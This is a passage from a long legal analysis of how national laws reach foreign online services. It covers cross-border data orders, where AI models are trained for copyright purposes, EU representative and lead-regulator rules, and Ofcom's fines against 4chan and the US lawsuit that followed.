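Bill C-22, a proposed Canadian law, is some evidence for the critics' view. It would let courts authorise the police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms, a change Geist expects to weaken privacy safeguards. The police would hardly need this power if the existing orders clearly covered foreign companies, though governments sometimes legislate just to remove doubt.

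OVHcloud challenged the ruling in a higher Ontario court in October 2025. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstructing justice, and said it would fight the charges. It maintains that the law of the place where data is stored governs the data, which is Byrne's rule applied to files. OVHcloud cannot guarantee this to customers while the group has two data centres in Canada that a Canadian court can reach. When it announced the charges, the police had been seeking the data for 27 months, although French authorities had indicated they could process a treaty request within weeks.

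### The EU's evidence orders

Under the EU's E-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state can directly order a service provider established or represented in another to produce or preserve data for a criminal case. Providers generally have ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*.

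The EU's e-evidence rules apply wherever the data is stored. eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* explains that the EU wanted to deal with "loss of location", the difficulty that Google's system had created for the police in Philadelphia. The rules cover providers that offer services in the EU, and each must name someone there to receive the orders (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026). A provider that ignores the rules risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

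If the police investigating OVHcloud's four addresses had been Belgian, a Belgian judge could now send an order to OVHcloud in France and normally expect the data within ten days. France accepts such orders because they are part of a system with agreed safeguards and grounds for refusal. It objects to how Canada sought the data, not to OVHcloud handing it over.

A provider can object that an order would make it break the law of a country outside the EU, and a court then weighs the interests on each side. But the provider cannot object merely because the data is stored outside the EU. The EU is stricter about foreign orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The EU could defend the difference by pointing out that it orders data only from companies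 that do business in Europe, but the Canadian police could make much the same argument about OVHcloud.

Denmark is not bound by the system, and Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states have implemented it.

So authorities in America, Canada and the EU can order a company to hand over data it can obtain, even if the data is stored abroad. Storing customers' messages in another country does little to keep them from the police if the company's staff can still open them. The company can do much more by not keeping the messages, or by letting only customers hold the keys, since the EU's E-Evidence Regulation does not require providers to retain or decrypt data.

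Moving personal data abroad can add to a company's legal problems. The GDPR allows companies to send it out of the EU only under certain conditions. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for the way it transferred Europeans' data to the United States.

### Training Stable Diffusion outside Britain

Location matters more for training, because copyright law depends heavily on where someone makes a copy. To train a model on photographs, a developer first copies them onto its computers. Each country's copyright law covers copying done there, so a developer can choose between British and American law by choosing which country's data centre to use.

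In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the defendant was based in London but had trained its model abroad. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Getty withdrew the training claim during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can train abroad without being subject to British copyright law. That is probably right in practice, but the court never ruled on it because Getty had dropped the point.

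Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. In British law it can be unlawful to import an "infringing copy" of a work. That can include an article made abroad, such as a pirated book, if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was also an infringing copy brought into the UK, because people there could download its weights, the numbers a model learns during training.

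On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She accepted that an article need not be a physical object, so a model could in principle qualify. But it would have to contain, or have once contained, a copy of somebody's work, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures.

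Getty argues on appeal that something can be an infringing copy without involving an actual copy. In December 2025 the judge gave it permission to appeal, writing that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Even if Getty wins, a developer might avoid the ruling by moving its servers. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the model's weights enter Britain only when someone downloads them. People who use the web version send requests to a model on servers abroad, so nobody imports the weights. On this one point, the location of the servers might come close to deciding which country's law applies to the site.

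Training its model abroad did not protect Stability from a British trade mark claim about what users in the UK saw. Getty won that claim, though only narrowly in scope, because some versions of the model had generated images with copies of Getty's watermark for those users. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge refused Stability permission to appeal that finding, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

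### Song lyrics in Munich

One week after the London judgment, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the judges thought the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text inside a model counts as a copy under copyright law.

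The judges appear to have looked at what OpenAI's finished models contained, which allowed them to apply German law. They did not make the case depend on where OpenAI had trained the models. Peterka Partners observe that relying on the place of training would probably have led the judges to American law.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored no pictures, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models did store lyrics. A British judge who accepted the Munich evidence might well treat such a model as an infringing copy, even under Smith's definition.

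The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply with the storage part of the order by keeping the models on machines in another country. But GEMA could still complain if ChatGPT displayed the lyrics to somebody in Hamburg.

The ruling is not final, and OpenAI's case is now before a higher court in Munich. The lower court's judges had mentioned a Hungarian case in which the EU's Court of Justice is to clarify related questions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

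### Recital 106

The EU's AI Act instead makes respect for copyright a condition of selling a model. Article 53 requires model providers to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs, which let copyright owners forbid others to copy their work for automated analysis. Recital 106 says this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" take place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by training where copyright standards are lower.

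Suppose an American developer trains a model in Virginia on articles from a French newspaper that has opted out. If the developer never offers the model in Europe, recital 106 has no effect on it. If the developer sells the model in France, it needs a policy of respecting the opt-out, even though the copying took place in Virginia.

A reasonable objection is that EU copyright law does not normally cover copying in Virginia, so a developer could claim to comply with it fully while ignoring every opt-out there. Only the recital rules this out, and it is not binding. The best reply is that Article 53 would achieve very little without the recital's reading, since so much training takes place outside Europe. The EU can also set conditions for products sold on its market.

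Even on the wide reading, the newspaper gets less than it would from a copyright claim. The Commission can fine the developer for a breach, but the breach does not make the copying in Virginia an infringement of French copyright. The newspaper would still have to find a copy or a model's answer in France that infringes its copyright, or sue in America. Britain has no equivalent of recital 106, so training abroad protects a developer more from British law than from EU law.

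### A sea platform and a bunker

HavenCo was one of two hosting companies that tried to sell their location as legal protection. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the coast of Suffolk. Roy Bates, a former British army major, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it an independent country, which no state has recognised. HavenCo offered to host almost anything, but not child pornography or spam. Britain had extended its territorial waters from three to twelve nautical miles in 1987, so the British government considered the platform to be in Britain.

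HavenCo failed as a business, though no government ever raided it. At one point it had only about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos. Everything the platform needed had to come by boat, and its internet connection depended on companies ashore, which a government could have pressured. Casinos could also find a tolerant government in Antigua, which had ordinary roads and courts.

The founders fell out, and the Bates family took control of the company. The family had turned down a plan by Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, for a film-streaming service. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor who published a history of HavenCo in 2012, stresses that Lackey had no legal recourse against the takeover because he had chosen a place that the family ruled with almost no law. The site was offline by 2008.

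From 2013 a group led by a Dutchman ran CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany. Its customers included Wall Street Market, one of the largest online drug markets of the time. In September 2019 about 650 police officers took part in a raid and seized roughly 400 servers. CyberBunker relied on thick walls that could have survived a bombing, but the police had a legal right to enter because the bunker was on German territory.

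In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced the leader to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding roughly 249,000 crimes by their customers, because prosecutors had not proved that the defendants knew about the specific offences. Germany's highest criminal court largely upheld the verdict in 2023. People who run a hosting business without asking customers questions may therefore avoid responsibility for individual customers' crimes but still go to prison for running the business.

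### What a server move achieves

The main benefit of moving the machines abroad is that the local police can no longer seize them. In May 2006, Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site for sharing films and music, and within days the site was running again from the Netherlands. The move didn't protect the people behind the site, whom a Swedish court convicted in 2009.

The hosting provider that left London is better placed, because its staff moved too. While its servers were in London, British police with a warrant could have seized them, and the service might have gone down for every user worldwide. Now the police would need American help to seize a machine, and an American judge would apply American standards. The agreement between the two countries makes data about a British suspect easier to get. But it only removes the American ban on answering British orders,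 and does not commit American courts to enforcing them.

But the company has also put its equipment within reach of American police and copyright claims. The move may be worthwhile for a site whose users post things that are lawful in America but not in Britain, and a mistake for one that mostly attracts copyright complaints.

The move also limits how much the company can lose in a dispute with Britain. If its servers had stayed in London, a seizure could have stopped all of the £20 million it earns a year. With the servers in America, British authorities can still threaten the £2 million from British users, but the other £18 million no longer depends on machines in Britain.

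## Local representatives and the choice of regulator within Europe

A regulator that wants to act against a company abroad first needs somebody to write to. Many EU laws therefore require foreign companies to appoint a legal representative, a person or firm in the EU that receives orders for the company and, under some laws, can be liable if the company breaks the rules. The hosting provider that left London for the United States never had an office in the EU, so it needed representatives there for its Irish users even before it moved. The move added one more, because Britain's version of the GDPR makes the same demand of companies outside the UK. (The Online Safety Act does not.)

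The representative doesn't have to be an employee. The European Data Protection Board accepts law firms, consultancies and other private companies as GDPR representatives, and one representative can act for several clients. Appointing a representative doesn't give a company an establishment in the EU. If it did, a company in Texas that hired a law firm in Dublin might bring much more of its data under the GDPR.

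### What representatives do and what they risk

Article 27 of the GDPR requires companies with no EU establishment to appoint a representative in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor them. A company is exempt if it handles these people's data only occasionally, is unlikely to put them at risk, and does not use sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The European Data Protection Board takes "occasional" to mean outside the company's regular business, so an online shop that regularly delivers to France would not qualify for the exemption.

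The representative must be in a member state where some of the people whose personal data the company uses are located. It passes their requests on to the company, deals with regulators, and keeps a record of how the company uses that data. A regulator can address the company's fine to the representative, but the representative is liable only for its own duties, such as producing that record.

In 2021 an English judge similarly ruled that a representative is not liable for the company's breaches of the GDPR. World Compliance, an American company, ran a database that included information about Baldo Sansó Rondón, and had named LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK as its representative. Rondón sued LexisNexis for World Compliance's alleged breaches. He based his claim on a GDPR recital, quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*, under which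 a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she reasoned that if the GDPR had been meant to make representatives liable, its articles would have said so more clearly.

Article 13 of the Digital Services Act requires every intermediary that offers services in the EU without an establishment there to appoint a representative. This includes small companies, even though they are exempt from publishing the Act's yearly reports on content moderation. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the company must give its representative enough power and resources to comply with regulators' decisions, so a firm that merely forwards letters would not qualify. Authorities must also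 be able to hold the representative liable if the company breaks the Act. The terrorist content regulation has a similar rule.

Foreign providers of general-purpose models need a representative under the AI Act too. *Article 54* exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. For high-risk systems, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why. This gives the representative a strong reason to check on the provider, but it may also make the provider careful about what it shares.

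| | GDPR, Article 27 | Digital Services Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Articles 22 and 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint a representative | Companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor them | Intermediaries outside the EU that offer services there | Providers outside the EU of high-risk systems or general-purpose models |
| Main exemptions | Occasional, low-risk processing; public bodies | None | Open-source models without systemic risk |
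| Is the representative liable? | Only for its own duties | Yes, also for the company's breaches | For its own duties |
| What can happen if there is none | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | Fine of up to 6% of turnover; any member state can act | Restriction or ban; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Under the AI Act, according to Friedl (2025), authorities first treat a missing representative as a formal breach, then restrict or prohibit the system or model if the provider does not correct it. Taylor Wessing (2025) says the representative itself may also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act clearly allows such fines for high-risk systems, but its article on fines for general-purpose models mentions only providers.

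### From one law to twelve

Schrepel calls these provisions "conscription clauses" and found them in 12 of the 34 EU digital acts. Until 2021, the GDPR was the only one of these acts with such a clause. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 had imposed a similar duty, but the rapid spread of these clauses is new.

The newer clauses also tend to be stricter. Taylor Wessing observes that they increasingly make representatives liable, which the early ones hardly ever did. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a representative can be liable for a foreign manufacturer's defective products. If a Korean robot vacuum cleaner burns down a flat in Lyon, the owner could claim against the manufacturer's EU representative instead of suing in Seoul.

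The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with computer failures in finance, goes further by requiring some foreign suppliers to have a subsidiary in the EU. Once regulators designate a foreign technology supplier as critical, EU financial firms may use it only if it sets up that subsidiary within 12 months. If an American cloud company refuses, the EU can order a bank in Frankfurt to find another supplier instead of pursuing the company in America. This is a much stronger threat than a fine, but it works only where the customers are closely regulated. It would not work against a discussion forum, for example, because no regulator could realistically check which forums millions of Europeans use.

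An ordinary representative is less useful to the regulator. It can receive an order within minutes, but it usually holds none of the company's money, and a company that intends to ignore European law is unlikely to appoint one. Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of Art 27 representative liability under the EU GDPR* reports that in May 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a site that publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers, €525,000 for having no representative. The authority still had nobody in the EU to collect the fine from.

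### Choosing a regulator by hiring a law firm

Under the Digital Services Act, a foreign company without an EU establishment comes under the regulator of the member state where its representative is. The company may choose any member state in which it offers its services. A Canadian social network with users all over Europe could therefore choose between Finnish and Maltese supervision by hiring a lawyer in Helsinki or Valletta, without moving a single employee. (The European Commission has the main role for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.)

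If the company appoints no representative, every member state may act against it. A regulator that plans to act must notify the others, which cannot then open a case about the same infringement. Schrepel writes that all of them can pursue the company at once, which slightly overstates what the Act allows. The company still cannot predict which of the 27 countries will act first, and another could open a case about a different infringement.

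A representative does not simplify matters in the same way under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023), a company with only a representative in the EU must deal with the authority of every member state where it is active. This is a particular burden after a data breach. JD Supra's *EDPB's October plenary* (2022) describes a proposal, which the Board later adopted, that such a company report a breach to the authority in each member state with affected people. The GDPR generally allows 72 hours for this, so a company with users across the EU might have to send at least 27 reports in three days.

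### The country-of-origin rule

A company that moves from one EU member state to another can change its regulator. The country-of-origin rule in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 makes the member state where an online service is established its main supervisor. Other member states must normally let the service in without adding their own requirements. Google, Meta and TikTok have their main EU establishment in Ireland, according to William Fry's *Online Platform Regulation*, and they relied on this rule when Austria tried to regulate them.

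In 2021 Austria passed a law requiring communication platforms, domestic and foreign, to set up systems for reporting illegal content and publish regular reports on it. Its regulator, KommAustria, could impose fines of up to €10 million. The Irish subsidiaries of the three companies argued that only Ireland could impose such duties on them. The Austrian government could point to an exception in the directive that lets a member state act against a foreign service to protect interests such as public policy, health or consumers.

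On 9 November 2023, in *Google Ireland v. KommAustria*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) sided with the companies. According to the ICLR law report, the judges held that the exception for measures against a "given information society service" does not cover a law for a whole category of services. The main reasons, according to the CJEU's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), were that letting Austria impose general duties on platforms established in Ireland would encroach on Ireland's powers and make platforms follow many countries' laws at once.

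Johnson and Post's 1996 objection to national internet law thus succeeded inside the EU, where member states had agreed by treaty to trust each other's regulators, but no such agreement protects an American company from Austrian law.

### French age checks

The ruling did not settle what a member state can do about a particular foreign site. France makes it a crime to let children see pornography, and its media regulator, Arcom, can order sites to check visitors' ages. WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, two Czech companies that run pornographic sites available in France, challenged the rules before France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

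On 16 June 2026 the CJEU confirmed that the country-of-origin rule covers age checks, even though the duty comes partly from general criminal law. *Information society services* (CJEU, 2026) sets out the conditions under which France may still impose checks on a company in another member state. The measure must be proportionate, serve a recognised aim such as protecting children, and target a specific service that endangers that aim. Unless the matter is urgent, France must also ask the company's home state to act first, and notify that state and the Commission before acting.

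France can therefore keep its general law, but must apply it to companies elsewhere in the EU through individual decisions. Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, gives the example of formal notices to identified operators. Austria, by contrast, had automatically placed every platform under the same duties. If France wanted age checks on 50 sites based in other member states, it would need 50 decisions. That is slow, but a regulator could start with the sites that most French teenagers visit. The French court still has to decide whether the measures meet the conditions.

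The ruling makes moving within the EU less useful for escaping strict rules on serious matters. Moving out of the EU would be worse for a company, because the directive protects only companies established in the EU. If WebGroup moved from Prague to Florida, France would no longer have to ask the Czech authorities to act before taking action itself.

The same judgment dealt with Coyote System, a French company whose driving app passes on drivers' warnings about police checks. The judges held that a provider controls users' information if its algorithm determines how and in what order that information appears. Such a provider cannot rely on the EU rule that normally protects hosts from liability for what users post. Many social networks rank posts by algorithm, so the ruling could matter to them far more than which member state they choose.

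### Lead authorities under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, if a company with an EU establishment handles data across borders, one national authority takes the lead and the others cooperate with it. The lead authority is normally that of the country where the company has its central administration in the EU. The alternative, according to Mondaq's *EDPB provides guidance on determining a main establishment*, is having to deal with authorities in up to 27 countries.

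The lead regulator depends on where a company makes its decisions about data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank runs its banking business from Frankfurt, but its Vienna office makes all the decisions about insurance data. A German authority therefore leads on banking and the Austrian authority on insurance. A company has to support its choice of lead regulator with evidence, and other authorities can challenge it, because the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping", or picking a country merely for its regulator.

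This could be a problem for American companies that decide everything at home. The 2023 guidelines suggested that such a company name an EU office with the authority to carry out its decisions and enough assets to take responsibility for them. The EDPB set a stricter test in a 2024 opinion requested by the French authority. An office now qualifies only if it decides why and how the company uses data and has the power to carry out those decisions. An American company with a sales team in Dublin therefore does not get the Irish authority as its lead if its managers in California make those decisions.

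Clearview AI had no EU office at all, so it had no lead authority either, and four national authorities each fined it separately.

The hosting provider that left London could avoid that position by opening an office in Dublin. Suppose that it has also gained users in France and Germany. It would have these options:

| | American office, no representative | American office, Irish representative | Main office in Dublin |
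|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Authorities in all three countries | Authorities in all three countries | Irish authority leads |
| Digital Services Act | Any member state | Ireland | Ireland |
| French age-check rules, if they apply | France can act directly | France can act directly | France must normally ask Ireland first |
| Data about American users | Mostly outside the GDPR | Mostly outside the GDPR | Inside it if Dublin's activities involve the data |

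Opening an office in Dublin is a good choice for a company that intends to comply and has many European users but few elsewhere, though the Irish authorities could then act against that office and its money. If the company earns most of its revenue from Americans, appointing an Irish representative is probably better, because the company would then have a single regulator under the Digital Services Act without bringing its American data under the GDPR. Neither option changes the company's legal duties to its British users.

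### Cost, delay and pressure on staff

Critics object that representatives cost too much for small services. If a law firm charges €1,000 a year, a company with revenue of £20 million will hardly notice, but the fee might use up all of a hobby forum's donations. Representatives probably charge more if they can be held liable. While Rondón's case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, JD Supra published a warning that, depending on the result, Britain's duty to appoint a representative could become less practical and more expensive.

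In defence of the requirement, representatives can share their costs among many clients, and a forum with only a few European readers is usually outside the Digital Services Act. But a small forum that a court would consider to be targeting Finland would still have to appoint one. The Act already requires every intermediary to publish an electronic contact point for regulators, so for a tiny service a representative adds little except another party that regulators can fine. The EU could exempt such services at little risk.

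Another complaint is that lead regulators, above all the Irish one, are slow and lenient with the large companies they supervise. The Irish regulator opened an investigation into WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the EDPB told it to reconsider, and in September 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. In the case that led to Meta's €1.2 billion fine, the Irish regulator proposed no fine, and the EDPB ordered it to impose one.

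These cases support the complaint, but they also show that other countries can overrule a lenient lead authority. Companies' advocates still prefer the system to its alternatives. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2022), which is attached to an American law firm, called it essential for consistent enforcement, and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) warned that weakening it would lead to conflicting decisions. Both groups have an interest in defending the system, though Clearview's four separate cases suggest that their concern about duplication is reasonable.

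The Digital Services Act includes deadlines meant to prevent delays. If a suspected breach harms people in one country, that country's regulator can ask the company's home regulator to act, and must normally get an answer within two months. If no answer comes, or the board of national regulators disagrees with it, the board can refer the case to the Commission, which has two months to assess it. The Commission can then ask the home regulator to review the matter and report back within two more months. The Commission cannot simply take over a case against a smaller platform, so a reluctant regulator could still delay it for half a year or more. From April 2027, a separate EU regulation will limit most cross-border GDPR investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex ones.

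The most serious objection to requiring local representatives is that a government can threaten people it can arrest. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. A Russian law passed that summer required foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open a local office, which would give officials more people to threaten. Turkey has required large social networks to appoint a local representative since 2020. A network that refuses risks fines, a ban on Turkish advertising and finally a bandwidth cut of up to 90%. By March 2021, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had agreed to comply. Brazil's demand that X name a representative later raised similar fears.

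European lawmakers can answer that their representatives may be outside firms, that the penalties are mainly financial, and that independent courts review them. These differences are real but come from Europe's courts, not from the duty to appoint a representative, which looks much the same in Turkey. A company can therefore appoint representatives in countries whose courts it trusts and keep its staff out of the others. But it may lose those other markets, as Turkey's bandwidth rule was designed to ensure.

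## Fining a company that has nothing in the country

Britain's Online Safety Act does not require foreign companies to appoint a representative, so Ofcom has to deal with them directly. It has fined 4chan at least £546,000. 4chan has no office, staff or known assets in Britain and has paid nothing. To collect from a company like this, a regulator has to notify it, set the amount, seize whatever it owns locally and ask a foreign court for the rest.

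### Serving the notice

Ofcom often begins with an information notice, a formal demand for documents or figures. If it concludes that a company has probably broken the Act, it sends a provisional notice that gives its reasons and may propose a fine. The company can object before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom sent its notices to 4chan by email, as the Act allows.

States usually deliver binding legal papers abroad through treaties. If a shopkeeper in Leeds sues a supplier in Ohio, the papers can go under the Hague Service Convention to an American central authority, which arranges delivery. In a criminal investigation, British authorities would use the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. Their request would go through the US Justice Department, and an American court could refuse to order anyone to hand over evidence.

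Neither treaty clearly covers a regulator's notice, which is not a civil claim and is usually not part of a criminal case. Byrne (2026) argues in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* that regulators avoid the treaties because they know American courts would be unlikely to recognise their orders. Byrne represents 4chan and has helped to write American bills against foreign speech laws, so these posts are advocacy. Regulators may simply send notices by email because it is quick and cheap.

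The method of service matters more in some courts than in others. An English court would accept service by email if the Act permits it, so a company could not protect a bank account in London by objecting that it was served by email. The same objection might succeed in America.

A federal judge in Florida accepted this argument in February 2025. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered Rumble, a video platform based in Florida, to close the accounts of a Brazilian commentator living in the United States. Rumble and Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social and relies on Rumble's technology, sued and asked for an emergency order to stop de Moraes from enforcing his demands.

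In *Trump Media v. de Moraes*, Judge Mary Scriven refused to block enforcement of the Brazilian orders because she thought the companies did not need that protection. Nobody had served the orders under the Hague convention or the legal assistance treaty between Brazil and the United States, so the companies did not have to obey them and nobody in the United States had to help enforce them. If anyone tried to enforce them, the companies could come back to court.

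Rumble and Trump Media lost their motion but got most of what they wanted. But the ruling protects them only against orders sent outside the treaty process. If Brazil had used a treaty, Scriven might have had to decide whether the orders conflicted with the First Amendment.

### An £18 million ceiling and a £300,000 bank account

Under the Online Safety Act, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Qualifying revenue is roughly what the company earns from services the Act covers. The hosting provider that left London for the United States earns £20 million a year. Ten percent of that is £2 million, so its maximum fine is £18 million, which is 90% of its annual revenue and nine times what it earns from Britain in a year.

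The fixed sum is the higher of the two for any company with revenue below £180 million, so the maximum fine is largest relative to revenue for small companies. But Ofcom has to keep its fines proportionate, and those it has imposed are far below the maximum. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines totalling just over £7 million, an average of about £230,000.

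If a company does not pay a fine but has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a British court to confirm the debt and send bailiffs to seize property. A court can also order a bank to pay Ofcom from the company's account. The hosting provider has £300,000 in its British account, which is less than 2% of the £18 million ceiling but would cover an average fine.

The company would have time to move the money. Two months passed between Ofcom's provisional notice to 4chan and the first fine. Ofcom could ask a court to freeze the account in the meantime, but it would need evidence of a real risk that the company would move its assets out of reach.

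Ofcom might also be able to intercept payments from British customers. If British firms buy £1 million of advertising a year from the company and pay monthly, they owe it about £80,000 at any time, and a court could order them to pay Ofcom instead.

| Where the company's money is | What Ofcom would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| British bank account | A British court order to the bank | Ofcom collects, unless the company has emptied the account |
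| British advertisers' unpaid bills | A British court order to each advertiser | Ofcom collects small sums |
| Irish bank account | Help from an Irish court | Probably refused |
| American bank account | Help from an American court | Almost certainly refused |

Collecting a fine abroad is hard even before a court is involved. Griffiths explains that Ofcom often needs foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists to find out who owns a service and where the money is. Some companies have deliberately registered in places where the public register contains little about them.

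Treaties on judgments do not help regulators much either. Since July 2025, Britain has belonged to the Hague Judgments Convention, under which many European countries enforce one another's civil judgments. But the convention excludes administrative matters, which should include a regulator's fines, and the United States has not ratified it.

### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

On 14 April 2025, Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its written risk assessment for illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither. According to 4chan, Ofcom warned it of arrest, up to two years in prison, and a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of turnover. In the court opinion that Reason excerpts, the only punishment the judge mentions for ignoring such a notice is a fine.

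On 12 August 2025, Ofcom sent 4chan a provisional decision proposing a fine of £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to sixty days. 4chan replied that Ofcom had not served it properly and that the First Amendment protected it. On 13 October, Ofcom imposed the £20,000 fine for two failures to provide information (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications imposed a penalty of GBP 20'000 on 4chan*).

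The larger penalties came in March 2026. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, breaks them down by breach:

| Date | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Failing to answer information requests | £20,000 |
| After October 2025 | Daily penalties for still not answering | £6,000 |
| March 2026 | No age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 |
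| March 2026 | Failings over the illegal content risk assessment | £50,000 |
| March 2026 | Missing information in the terms of service | £20,000 |

Byrne writes that Ofcom imposed the £520,000 fine in March because 4chan refused to expose its anonymous users and had not paid the first fine. Neither reason appears in Curcio's breakdown of the fine. Byrne may be referring to age checks, which can require users to show identity documents. Checking a user's age does not mean publishing their name, though the worry is reasonable on an anonymous forum.

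4chan has treated the demands as a joke. When Ofcom sent payment details for the £520,000, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. He had sent such pictures before and estimates that four of these emails took about half an hour in total. Ofcom had the equivalent of 0.9 to 2.6 full-time staff on the case each month for nine months, according to figures released under Britain's freedom of information law. Byrne estimates that this came to roughly 2,800 hours, not counting the court case.

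### The lawsuit in Washington

4chan sued Ofcom on 27 August 2025, before receiving its first fine. It filed the case in a federal court in Washington, DC, together with Lolcow, which runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum. 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over its Age Verification Law* reports that the two companies described Ofcom's threats and fines as foreign judgments that would restrict speech. They wanted the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them.

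Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* sets out their arguments. They said that Ofcom's emails had no legal effect in America because Ofcom had bypassed the legal assistance treaty, and that the Act violated the Constitution. They also relied on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what users post.

The free speech argument is the strongest of these, because much of the content the Act requires platforms to deal with is legal in America. The companies also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which limits official searches, and the Fifth, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Byrne calls the risk assessment a coerced confession. The Fifth Amendment argument is weak, because American courts do not give companies the privilege against self-incrimination.

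In December 2025, Ofcom asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it was part of a foreign state, according to MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025). Foreign sovereign immunity usually prevents people from suing a country or its agencies in another country's courts. The US Supreme Court recognised the principle in 1812, when it refused to let two Americans recover a ship in Philadelphia that had become a French warship. Congress wrote the modern rules into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976.

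The main exception covers commercial activity. If a foreign army buys boots from an American factory and does not pay, the factory can sue, because any business might buy boots. Another exception covers some injuries, but courts apply it only if the whole wrong took place in the United States. In 2017 an appeals court held that a man in Maryland could not sue Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

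4chan and Lolcow argued that Ofcom's conduct was commercial. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected this argument because private businesses do not issue regulatory demands and fines, and he dismissed the case. The companies also complained that it would be perverse for Ofcom to threaten Americans while remaining immune from their lawsuits. Contreras replied that Congress could change the immunity rules.

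Byrne objects that Ofcom calls itself an independent regulator at home and an arm of the state in America. These descriptions are less contradictory than they seem, because the 1976 Act expressly covers agencies that are legally separate from their government, and a regulator can exercise state power while being independent of ministers.

Contreras wrote that the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He noted that they could challenge the fines in Britain, or defend themselves in America if Ofcom ever tried to collect there. In passages quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), he wrote that judges in the United States "generally decline to enforce foreign judgments" that conflict with the Constitution. He added that if the judgment was a penalty, the companies might find "a receptive audience" even without a constitutional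 argument.

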